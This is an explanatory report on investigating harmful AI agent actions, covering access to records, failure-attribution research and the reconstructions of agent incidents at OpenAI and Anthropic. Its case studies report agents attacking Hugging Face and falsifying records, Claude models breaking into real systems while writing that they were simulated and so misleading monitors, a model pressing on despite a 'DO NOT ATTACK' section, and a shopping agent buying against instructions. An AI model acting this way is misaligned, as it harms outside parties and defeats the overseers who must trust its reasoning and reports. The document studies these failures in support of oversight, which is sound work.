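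Another EU proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have filled part of this gap. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, in some cases before the victim had sued. If a company refused, the court would have presumed it had breached its duty of care. The directive would have applied to fault-based claims under national law, which in some countries can cover lost money. But most shopping agents aren't high-risk, so the disclosure order wouldn't have covered the shirt either.

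The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Some politicians want new rules on AI liability. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) includes an interview with one of them, European Parliament member Brando Benifei, about the gaps the withdrawal left. The centrist parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

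### What customers can get without suing

A US bank that rejects a customer's claim under Regulation E must explain its findings in writing and, if the customer asks, provide copies of the documents it relied on. The documents might show when the payment went through and which card the agent used, but the bank doesn't have the agent's transcript.

Customers in the EU can try to get these records under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The request is normally free and doesn't need a reason. The company has a month to answer, or up to three months if the request is complicated. Britain has kept this right, and California has a similar one. When an AI agent shops for a user, much of the transcript is probably personal data about that user.

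In a 2023 case against Austria's postal service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company must normally name the recipients of someone's data if that person asks, instead of describing them by category. A user could therefore ask their agent's provider which companies the agent had sent their address to.

Another case that year concerned access logs. A customer and former employee of the Finnish bank Pankki S wanted to know who had looked at his records. The court held that he was entitled to know when and why the bank had consulted his data, but not normally which employees had done it, because the employees had rights too. If an AI agent had looked at the records, the bank would have less reason to withhold the agent's name.

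The right has several limits:

- It covers only data about the person asking. The provider can remove other people's data and, in some cases, trade secrets such as the agent's standing instructions.
- It covers only what the company still has. The GDPR's preamble advises companies against keeping personal data just so that they can answer future requests.
- Companies have no such right, so a small business can't use it to find out what its purchasing agent did.
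- It may get narrower. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A provider might use such a rule against a customer who was gathering evidence for a refund.

### A bystander who didn't know whom to ask

Hugging Face was effectively a bystander when OpenAI's agents attacked it. It had good records of its own, and its investigators counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*. But Hugging Face couldn't tell from its logs whose agents these were. It contacted the FBI before OpenAI had realised that its own models were responsible. OpenAI took at least a week from the first sign of trouble to realise this.

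Writing to OpenAI on the first day might not have helped, since OpenAI didn't know either. Hugging Face is a technology company that can analyse an attack. But the agents also accessed five customer datasets, Xinhua reports, and the owners would have had little chance of finding out unless Hugging Face told them.

Courts can sometimes help a victim identify an unknown wrongdoer. In England, a court can order a company that was innocently involved in the wrongdoing to name the person responsible. This is called a Norwich Pharmacal order, after a 1974 case in which a drug company wanted the names of importers who were infringing its patent. In the United States, a victim can often sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the judge for an early subpoena to identify them. In both countries, the victim usually needs a lawyer and must know of at least one company that has the wrongdoer's name, but a person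 whose medical file reached a stranger might not know of any.

The GDPR is more useful to bystanders than most laws because its right of access doesn't depend on having an account. Companies must tell people about a data breach that is likely to put them at high risk, and anyone affected can complain to a data protection authority for free. If the authority investigates, it can use its own powers to trace the data from company to company.

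### Investigators with legal powers

After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to keep track of incidents like it and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations. The Decoder describes the access that METR said these researchers would need:

- **The models.** Investigators should be able to run every model involved and see whether it does the same thing in similar situations.
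- **The records.** They need complete transcripts of the incident, or the environment in which it happened so that they can reconstruct it.
- **The staff.** They should be able to interview employees.
- **The training data.** They should be able to search it with AI tools, for example to find out how often similar incidents happened during training. For the most thorough investigations, METR also suggests removing parts of the data and seeing how the model's behaviour changes.

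METR wrote this list for agents that break out of tests. A dispute about one purchase requires much less, and the transcript would usually be enough to settle it. But a regulator investigating why a provider's agents kept buying things against instructions might need everything on the list.

Companies can refuse such requests, or agree to them on their own conditions, as OpenAI did when it let METR study the attack. Some people therefore want a public body with legal powers. In 2017, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board for the United States, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents.

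When a plane crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board can take the wreckage and the flight recorders, and it can subpoena documents and witnesses. It lets the airline and the manufacturer contribute technical experts to the investigation, but not lawyers or insurers. It investigates to find the cause and prevent another crash, not to decide who pays. People who sue for damages can use the board's factual reports as evidence, but federal law bars them from using its conclusions. This gives companies less reason to withhold information from investigators.

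The United States has tried a weaker version for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the government set up in 2022, could not subpoena anyone. It still learned a lot about the 2023 theft of US government email from Microsoft's cloud, because Microsoft cooperated. In a September 2023 blog post, Microsoft had given a probable explanation of how the hackers got the key they used. The board found that Microsoft didn't know how they got it, and that the company had left the post uncorrected for months after admitting the mistake to the board. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members.

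An agency like this would investigate only a few serious incidents a year, so it would not investigate the purchase of one $30 shirt, but it might investigate a fault that made one provider's agents buy 100,000 of them.

### The case against wide access

A right to see records can also help someone obtain another person's data. In 2019 James Pavur, a researcher at Oxford, sent GDPR requests to 150 organisations in his fiancée's name, with her permission. About a quarter of those that held data about her released it after weak identity checks. An agent's transcript could be much more useful to a thief or an abusive ex-partner than a shop's order history, because the agent may have read the user's email, calendar and bank statements.

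Transcripts also contain other people's secrets. The best-known dispute over this arose in the copyright case that the *New York Times* brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's logs, partly to find out whether people were using the chatbot to read its articles without paying. OpenAI normally erased a chat within 30 days after the user deleted it, but in May 2025 a magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to keep all the output logs it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered most consumer accounts, whose users weren't parties to the case, and Wang turned down users who asked to intervene. The duty to keep new chats ended in September 2025.

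The news organisations asked OpenAI for 120 million chats, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed searching the sample itself and handing over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99% had nothing to do with the case. Wang ordered it to hand over the whole sample with identifying details removed, and the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld that order in January 2026.

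OpenAI's privacy concern was reasonable, since what people type into a chatbot can identify them even without a name. But under its proposal, the newspaper would have had to trust OpenAI, the defendant, to search for evidence against itself.

Most purchase disputes raise this problem far less. The shirt agent ran for two minutes, and the user whose privacy is at stake is the one complaining. A regulator or a group of customers who wanted to know how often a provider's agents ignore instructions would need a large sample of strangers' transcripts, and the ChatGPT case is a better guide to what would happen then.

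The GDPR requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need (data minimisation) and to delete it once they no longer need it. A provider could cite these rules as a reason to delete transcripts quickly, but the GDPR also lets companies refuse to erase data they need for legal claims. EU customers have 13 months to report a payment as unauthorised, so a provider could keep the part of a transcript that led up to a payment until that period ends, and delete the rest much sooner.

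Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as an agent's standing instructions and their methods for monitoring it. This concern is legitimate, especially when the person suing is a competitor, but courts routinely deal with it. American judges often let only outside lawyers and experts see sensitive documents. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of an Austrian woman who had failed an automated credit check for a phone contract of about €10 a month. It held that a company that wants to withhold information from a customer as a trade secret must show it to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the customer can see.

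Another compromise is for investigators to inspect the material on the company's own computers. OpenAI let the *New York Times* search its training data on two virtual machines that OpenAI had set up. In November 2024 OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased the newspaper's search results from one of them. OpenAI recovered most of the data but not the file names or folder structure, and the newspaper's lawyers said their experts had to redo a week's work.

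## Reconstruction: establishing what happened

Suppose a court has the provider's transcript, the shop's log and the bank's record of the charge for the unwanted shirt. Someone still has to combine them into one account of what happened. The work has five parts:

1. Find the relevant run. The user may have used the agent a dozen times that week, and only one run placed the order.
2. Put all the records on one clock.
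3. Link each action to the agent or person behind it. A shared order number makes this easy. Without one, the investigator has to match amounts and times, which can go wrong if the user bought two $28 shirts that morning.
4. Fill the gaps, for example by asking the shop for a product page that the provider didn't save, and mark anything that is still a guess.
5. Name the step at which things went wrong.

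Small clock errors can change who wins a dispute. Suppose the provider's log shows the order leaving at 9:16:04, the shop's log shows it arriving at 9:16:07, and the user pressed "stop" in the agent's app at 9:16:05. The order seems to have gone through two seconds after the user tried to stop it. But if the provider also recorded the shop's confirmation at 9:16:04.8, the shop must have logged the order before then. Its clock was therefore between 2.2 and 3 seconds fast, and the order went through before the user pressed "stop".

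The fifth part, establishing when things went wrong, is easy in the shirt example. The user had told the agent not to buy anything, so things went wrong no later than when the agent sent the "place order" call. Finding that point is much harder in longer jobs.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Suppose the agent that booked Wagman's family holiday misread the dates at step 3, compared flights for the wrong weekend at steps 4 to 9, and paid at step 10. Every step from the third onwards looks wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed a rule for identifying which step caused the failure. A step is a "decisive error" if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts, which here is step 3. The rule resembles the "but for" test, which courts use to decide whether the harm would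 have happened without the defendant's act.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures by 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together on questions with known answers. Three experts spent about 84 hours in total identifying the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion.

The researchers then gave the same logs to a language model, GPT-4o. It named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once, getting 53.5% right. Reading one step at a time worked best for naming the step, but GPT-4o still got only 14.2% right, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

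The best results of 2026 are much higher, though they depend heavily on the kind of failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used the same 184 failures in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. Their software works out which steps used information from earlier ones and traces the error back from the bad result. It then selects up to four possible causes and uses a model to judge whether fixing each one would have rescued the task. For 58 failures of a hand-designed system, it named the right agent 74.1% of the time and the right step 32.8% of the time. For the other 126, from teams of agents assembled by software, the figures were 66.7% and 50%. Those were the best step scores in their comparison. Like the 2025 work, they used GPT-4o, so the improvement came from the method, not a newer model.

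*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that its program, which learns from the wording of each step, scored 90.9% for the exact step. This result needs more caution because it came from failures that researchers had caused by planting an error. On failures that happened naturally, the program scored 27.1%.

Planted errors can leave traces that have little to do with the mistake itself. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one part of the same collection of planted errors, no written reasoning appears after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time. Real disputes are about natural failures, so 27.1% is probably the better guide to how well such a program would do.

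The first mistake in a long run is hard to locate. For *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026), people marked the first mistake in agents' attempts at coding, computer-use and science tasks, some 200 steps long. Six leading models then tried to find it. The best score for picking the exact step was 26.8% in the coding runs and 32.3% in the computer-use runs. When answers within three steps counted as correct, the best scores rose to about half. Even an approximate answer is useful to a person reading the transcript, because it suggests where to start. Newer models may do better, and a small model that the researchers trained for this task beat the much larger ones.

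Better tools won't always identify the step that caused a failure, because there may not be a single one. In about 43% of failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point, and the failure built up gradually. A court looking for one careless act to blame would have trouble with a run like that.

Starting from the end can also mislead an investigator. In 84% of the failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) describes an experiment that repeatedly restarted 47 failed coding runs from different points to estimate when each had become unrecoverable. The decisive step typically came 28% of the way through. Someone who begins at a bad payment and reads back a few steps may therefore stop well before reaching the step that caused it.

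### What counts as the mistake

Two investigators can agree on all the facts and still blame different steps. *TRACE* (2026) gives a staged example involving a payment. Company policy lets the accounts department pay invoices under $25,000 and requires procurement to review larger ones. An outdated instruction file gives the agent a limit of $50,000, so it sends a $45,000 invoice to accounts. Later steps then ignore two flags, one requiring procurement review and the other showing that approval is still pending.

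Under Zhang's rule, the decisive error is probably the step where the agent applied the wrong limit. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead blame a later step if it was supposed to catch the mistake and missed it, because the task could still have succeeded until then. A manager might reasonably blame whoever forgot to update the file, who doesn't appear in the transcript. If the file, the agent and the checking software came from three different companies, the choice of rule could decide which of them pays.

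Investigators also need to know what would have counted as success. In most of these experiments, the tasks had a correct answer or a test that the agent's work had to pass, but the holiday has neither. If the user never mentioned the beach, an investigator has to decide whether a hotel 40 minutes away was a failure before looking for the step that caused it.

### What missing records cost

Chen and colleagues measured how much it matters if some of the records are missing. They collected 220 failures with complete records, including everything that each agent had received before it acted. An AI investigator then tried to identify the agent and the step responsible, first with all the records and then with parts removed:

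| What the investigator had | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| **Complete records** | 66% | 30% |
| **No description of the task, the agents or how the system was set up** | 57% | 23% |
| **No record of what each agent received** | 56% | 19% |
| **Neither of these** | 54% | 17% |

The shop in the shirt dispute sees only what the agent sent, which is roughly the situation in the bottom row. If these results carry over, the shop can still work out fairly often which party made the mistake, but it will rarely find the step where it happened. Chen and colleagues also let the investigator restart the failed system and try out corrections, which an outsider can hardly ever do, and the step score still rose only to 33%.

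None of these scores is good enough to prove anything in court. A tool that names the right step a third of the time is usually wrong. Regulators could still use such tools to look for patterns. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods, applied to all the failures of one system, correctly identified the agent most often to blame.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the best-documented reconstruction so far, that of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between late July and mid-August. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

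The investigators needed all three visits to find the relevant runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and at first it gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, most of them chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. To test whether these were enough, the investigators took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that sent each one. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the investigators could find the sender's transcript for only three of those. OpenAI then did a larger check, which suggested that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

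For the last visit, OpenAI used a simpler and wider search, which picked up any run that had used the agents' main message board. This added more than 1,000 transcripts. When the investigators repeated their test with 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that had sent them and another six to a likely sender.

The wider set changed the account of what happened as well as adding detail. After the second visit, METR was still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. It could work out the order of events in the agents' largest joint projects only after it had the final set. An investigator who had stopped at 285 transcripts would have had plenty of material to work with and no obvious sign that most of the evidence was missing.

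The transcripts gave approximate start and end times, but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it couldn't recover in the time available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to see the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the rest by counting the steps in between. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 40 and 10:20 at step 60, they put step 50 at 10:10.

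They tested this by hiding times they knew and estimating them from the others. Over about 139,000 tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The largest error was about nine hours, and errors were probably larger where an agent had rarely seen the time. The estimates are accurate enough to reconstruct an attack that lasted days, but they would be no use for deciding whether a user pressed "stop" before or after the agent paid.

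Most of the transcripts also lacked a small part of what the agent had done, and METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. Agents had falsified small parts of some records, and the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed other cases.

### Using AI to read the records

The three investigators couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, since most were extremely long and many would have filled dozens of books. They gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages.

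METR reports that one AI analyst left out a large amount of data when making a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another described differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The investigators checked what they could, but the messages were hard to understand out of context, and so were the AI agents' reports. They expect that errors remain. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that they themselves couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI.

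The AI analysts also tended to repeat the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary didn't mention that an agent's conduct had been plainly malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was both an analyst and one of the models under investigation, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. METR saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

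Using a model from a different company would have solved only part of this problem, because Anthropic has seen something similar with its own monitoring. In one incident, its Claude Mythos 5 model attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. Anthropic now thinks the model had good reason to doubt that they were. When Anthropic later tested some of its new AI monitors on that transcript, they missed the attack because they accepted the model's explanation.

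In a commercial dispute, if a provider's agent wrote "the user has approved this" before it paid, an AI reviewer may well report that the user approved. Anyone relying on the review should therefore ask to see the user's actual message.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators, mostly about what the agents did, how they worked together and what reasons they gave. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. It also excluded unauthorised activity by agents in training, which had begun in May.

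The investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the published report. It removed some figures and technical details as intellectual property and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in the private version. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

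METR and Redwood thought the arrangement was a success, and METR called it "an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI gave the two groups unredacted transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers, and twice invited them back when they said the data was incomplete. METR took no payment apart from the credits.

The objection to the terms is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, chose what to leave out. Before the investigation began, METR had published a list of questions that such an inquiry could answer. The terms omit three of them: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down. The agreement did not cover whether OpenAI controlled its tests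 properly, which California is now suing over.

METR also admits that concern about future access affected some of its judgement calls about drafting and redactions, because a report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. It stands by its conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it is also a good argument for having investigators who can work without a company's invitation.

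The limits on the investigation's scope seem to have mattered more than the redactions. The investigators saw the raw transcripts, so OpenAI's later redactions to the public version mostly make it harder for readers to check the investigators' work. But nobody outside the company examined the questions that the agreement excluded, at least as part of this investigation.

Anthropic has since agreed to broader terms for METR's investigation of Anthropic's own incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, but Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs.

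### Searching 481 million transcripts

OpenAI knew there had been an attack and needed to find out who took part, whereas Anthropic had to find out whether there had been any attacks. Anthropic used AI to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission.

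In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, but only because staff had to gather the records again for METR. Claude had been able to reach the internet in those tests too, and the set contained a fourth incident, from January. The company had overlooked it because the search never covered the transcript, rather than because someone read the transcript and misjudged it.

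Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

That result is somewhat reassuring, but four known incidents are a small test of a search. A search that caught only half of such incidents would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four. Anthropic also knew what those four looked like when it designed the wider search, so they are an easier test than an unfamiliar kind of incident would be.

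### Doing this for a purchase

OpenAI and Anthropic each held nearly all the relevant records. When the first set of transcripts turned out to be too narrow, OpenAI could search its own computers again and have a better set ready within days. The records of a purchase are scattered among several companies, so no single search would find them all. The two cases are therefore good evidence of how hard it is to understand large numbers of records, but they reveal very little about the difficulty of getting records from outside parties.

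The records of a single purchase should be much easier to understand. The investigation at OpenAI used about $300 in credits for each transcript, ten times the price of the shirt, but those transcripts were enormous. The shirt agent ran for two minutes. The user could probably read its whole transcript in one short sitting, so most of the expense would be in obtaining it.

The test with 100 random messages is the most useful method to borrow. It worked because the investigators could check the transcripts against a list of messages from a separate source. For payments, banks' records provide such a list. A regulator could pick 100 disputed charges at random from those records and ask a provider to produce the run behind each one. If the provider could find only 30, the regulator would know not to trust any statistics the provider had calculated from its transcripts.

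The same test is much harder to do for personal data, because there may be no outside list to check the provider's transcripts against.

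## Explanation: establishing why the agent did it

Someone who asks why the agent bought the shirt may want to know the trigger, the stated reason or the actual cause. The trigger is the input that set off the purchase. The stated reason is what the model wrote in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. The actual cause is whatever made the model buy the shirt instead of stopping.

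Even a complete record may not show why an agent bought something. Suppose a user told an agent not to buy anything, and the provider saved everything that followed. The shop's page said "Only 2 left", the model wrote "Stock is low, so I should secure one for the user", and then it placed the order. The model might have bought the shirt even without the stock warning. Perhaps most of the shopping tasks in its training ended at a checkout, or perhaps the user's instruction had less effect after a dozen tool calls. The transcript could be identical in each case, but the remedy would be different. If the warning caused the purchase, the shop could reword its page. Otherwise the model might need retraining, which only the provider can do.

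### Anthropic's two accounts

Anthropic had complete transcripts of the three break-ins by Claude models that it disclosed in July 2026, but at first misjudged their cause. Its test prompts had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model.) The company said the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were part of the exercise. Its main evidence was that the models had written this.

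A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents partly to "motivated reasoning". On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July claim about what the models believed. It now identified two faults in the models' behaviour. They read the evidence selectively to justify carrying on (biased reasoning), and they tended to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm (recklessness). Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

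The July explanation was also more comfortable for a company that sells the model, because a configuration error is easier to fix. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was more cautious about a separate incident involving Claude Mythos 5. In August its researchers said they were not yet sure to what extent the agent had believed it was in a test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

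### How Anthropic tested the models' explanations

Anthropic began by reading Mythos 5's chain of thought. To check how the model had interpreted its situation, researchers showed fresh copies of it each reply it had received from outside software, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of these replies were signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised only 1% of them as real. It had treated 72% as part of a simulation and ignored the question of whether the other 27% were real. So the model could recognise the evidence but mostly didn't while working on the task.

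This method's weakness is that models leave things out of their reasoning. What they do write can also mislead the reader, as it did the AI monitors that missed Mythos 5's attack. One monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it had access to the reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed it. Investigators may therefore be wise to read what an agent did before they read its explanation.

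Anthropic's researchers also cut the transcript off at chosen points, added a question, and had the model answer it. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 of nearly 1,900, the share had fallen to about 15%. When the model acknowledged that harm was possible and researchers asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it went back to insisting that everything was simulated. It stopped or cut back its actions in only 7%.

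But the answers depended on how researchers asked. When they described the question as a private note that operators wouldn't read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. An investigator's choice of wording can therefore affect how often a model admits possible harm.

Rerunning the models from a chosen point with edited evidence was probably the most informative method. If Mythos 5 had acted because it thought everything was simulated, signs that the systems were real should have made it less likely to go ahead. At one decision point, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of runs with the original evidence and 88% with such signs added. But it took the next step outside its test environment in about 45% of runs in both cases.

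The stated belief was at least partly relevant. When researchers added an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet, the model never used its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reruns pointed to a different explanation for the behavior of Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that had written that its target was real. More evidence that the target was real made almost no difference, and the model still engaged with it in about two-thirds of runs. A notice that access was prohibited cut this to 23%, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on an assumption that it had permission, and it almost never checked whether it did.

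A third model, an internal research model, had stopped by itself once it recognised a real company. Anthropic cited this in July as a reason for cautious optimism. But when researchers reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It might have stopped later in some of the others, but one good decision in a transcript was poor evidence of how the model usually behaved.

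Reruns don't recreate the original situation exactly. In the longer reruns, another AI model imitated the replies from outside software. Each rerun also started partway through, so the model being tested could see what it had already done. Anthropic used AI models to classify most of the results as well, so it is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single percentage.

Anthropic's last method was to examine the models' internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it produces text. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns these numbers into a written description. In 234 actions, Mythos 5 had described its environment as simulated, but for 44 of them the tool's output suggested that the environment was real. The model may have had doubts that it didn't write down. But the tool's descriptions can be false, and Anthropic considers these results inconclusive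 by themselves.

In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator read a transcript and predicted whether a particular change to the prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internal activity, including a natural language autoencoder, didn't improve its predictions. The main tests used two fairly small models, so the tools might work better on Claude, but a court should not put much weight on them yet.

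Anthropic says it trusts the chain of thought and the follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. But the reruns seem to be stronger evidence of cause, because they don't depend on the model's account of itself. Even with all four methods, Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware that its reasoning was misleading.

AISI got similar results when it investigated its own incident. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 was relying on, adding facts showing that a real person would be harmed. After about four edits, the model usually said, when asked, that going ahead would be harmful and outside its task. With 16 edits, it still went ahead in every run. It went ahead in 3 of 25 runs even when the researchers added a section headed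 "DO NOT ATTACK".

### Whether written reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Researchers have studied this since well before the 2026 incidents. In experiments by Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023 and Yanda Chen and colleagues in 2025, models answered questions whose prompts contained a hint. They often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, according to *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites the 2025 result that when reasoning models relied on a hint, they acknowledged it less than 20% of the time.

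A chain of thought that leaves out a hint may be incomplete rather than false. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites work suggesting that a model may omit an influential hint because it has limited computation. That would make the model look less deceptive, but it doesn't help an investigator much, because the cause is still missing from the record.

Planted hints are also artificial. Karvonen and colleagues instead looked for odd behaviour in models' responses to ordinary prompts, mostly from real users. They collected 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator then ran 5 to 15 experiments on each odd behaviour, editing the prompt to see what changed. For example, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The names of two inputs, "max" and "min", had caused the error. When the investigator renamed them "a"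 and "b", it appeared in only one of 30 responses.

Another model invented a file name for a tool call because its instructions told it to reply with "NO other text". Without that rule, it reported that the file was missing. If something like this happened in a business, whoever wrote the instructions would be partly at fault.

When Karvonen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models, they found misleading chains of thought without planting anything. They also found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the written reasoning. These cases show that the problem occurs outside the hint experiments, but not how common it is among agents that shop or make payments.

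*Legibility is Not Interpretability* also cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to do the task. Deciding whether to press "buy" takes little reasoning, so the stated reason for the shirt purchase may be less reliable than the written reasoning for a difficult calculation.

An agent's action may also have no single cause. Aditya and Gerson asked a model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email to investors. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to surveil an ethnic minority. The model disclosed concerns to the investors in 65% of runs. Removing the ethical content from the files cut this to 35%. That was a much bigger effect than any other single change had, although ethics wasn't the model's most common stated reason. The rate fell to about 3% only when the researchers removed several possible motives together.

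### Rerunning the shirt purchase

To find out why the agent bought the shirt, the provider could restart the agent just before the order, using a simulated shop so that it doesn't buy more shirts. Suppose it buys the shirt in 60 of 100 unchanged reruns, 58 of 100 without the "Only 2 left" warning, and 5 of 100 when the user's ban appears again just before the order. The stock warning would then have had little or no effect, and the main problem would be that the ban came too early in the run.

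Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when Anthropic reminded it of the limits of its task immediately before it acted, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Cost needn't be an obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on computing for a complete investigation of one behaviour, although long agent runs would cost more. Access is a bigger problem, because reruns require the full transcript and the same version of the model. The shop and the user normally have neither, and the provider may have retired that version.

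The provider could also try many edits and report only the results that favor it. If a court wants to rely on reruns, the two sides should agree on the edits and the number of runs beforehand, and the provider should disclose every result.

Newer models are also harder to study this way because they often recognise a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of their reconstruction because they couldn't trust results from a model so aware of being in a simulation. An agent that realises the shop is fake might behave better or worse than it did with the real one.

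### When the law needs a reason

US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". As Guda and colleagues explain, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that lenders using AI couldn't pick reasons from a sample form if those weren't the real ones. The Bureau withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but Regulation B still applies.

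This comes close to requiring the actual cause. Suppose an agent refuses an applicant and gives "short employment history" as the reason. If it still refuses in nearly all reruns with a longer history, but usually approves the same applicant with a different postcode, the stated reason is probably wrong. The lender might also have a discrimination problem. Guda and colleagues point out that a prompt injection could also make a refusal notice inaccurate without the lender knowing. Lenders could avoid much of this difficulty by using agents to collect documents and a fixed scoring formula to make the decision.

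In the case of the Austrian woman refused a phone contract, the EU's Court of Justice similarly suggested that a company might explain an automated decision by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. Rerunning the agent with different data can provide that explanation.

Fraud depends on a person's state of mind. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), Britain's House of Lords held that a false statement is fraudulent if the person making it knows it is false, doesn't believe it, or is reckless about whether it is true. An honest belief is a defence, even an unreasonable one. If an agent were judged like a person, an account like Anthropic's from July would suggest an honest mistake, while one like September's would suggest recklessness.

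An agent isn't a legal person, so a court would probably look for a human's intent. If a seller told an agent to say that a damaged car had never been in an accident, that instruction would be the important evidence, and the model's reason for saying it would hardly matter. If the agent made up the statement by itself, perhaps no person intended to deceive the buyer. The buyer might then have to rely on a legal claim that doesn't require fraud.

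In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered a trading program that had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange argued that the sales were a mistake and that the seller had known this. The court looked at what the programmer had known, because the program could only do what its code determined. That approach fits an AI agent less well, because its developer doesn't choose each step.

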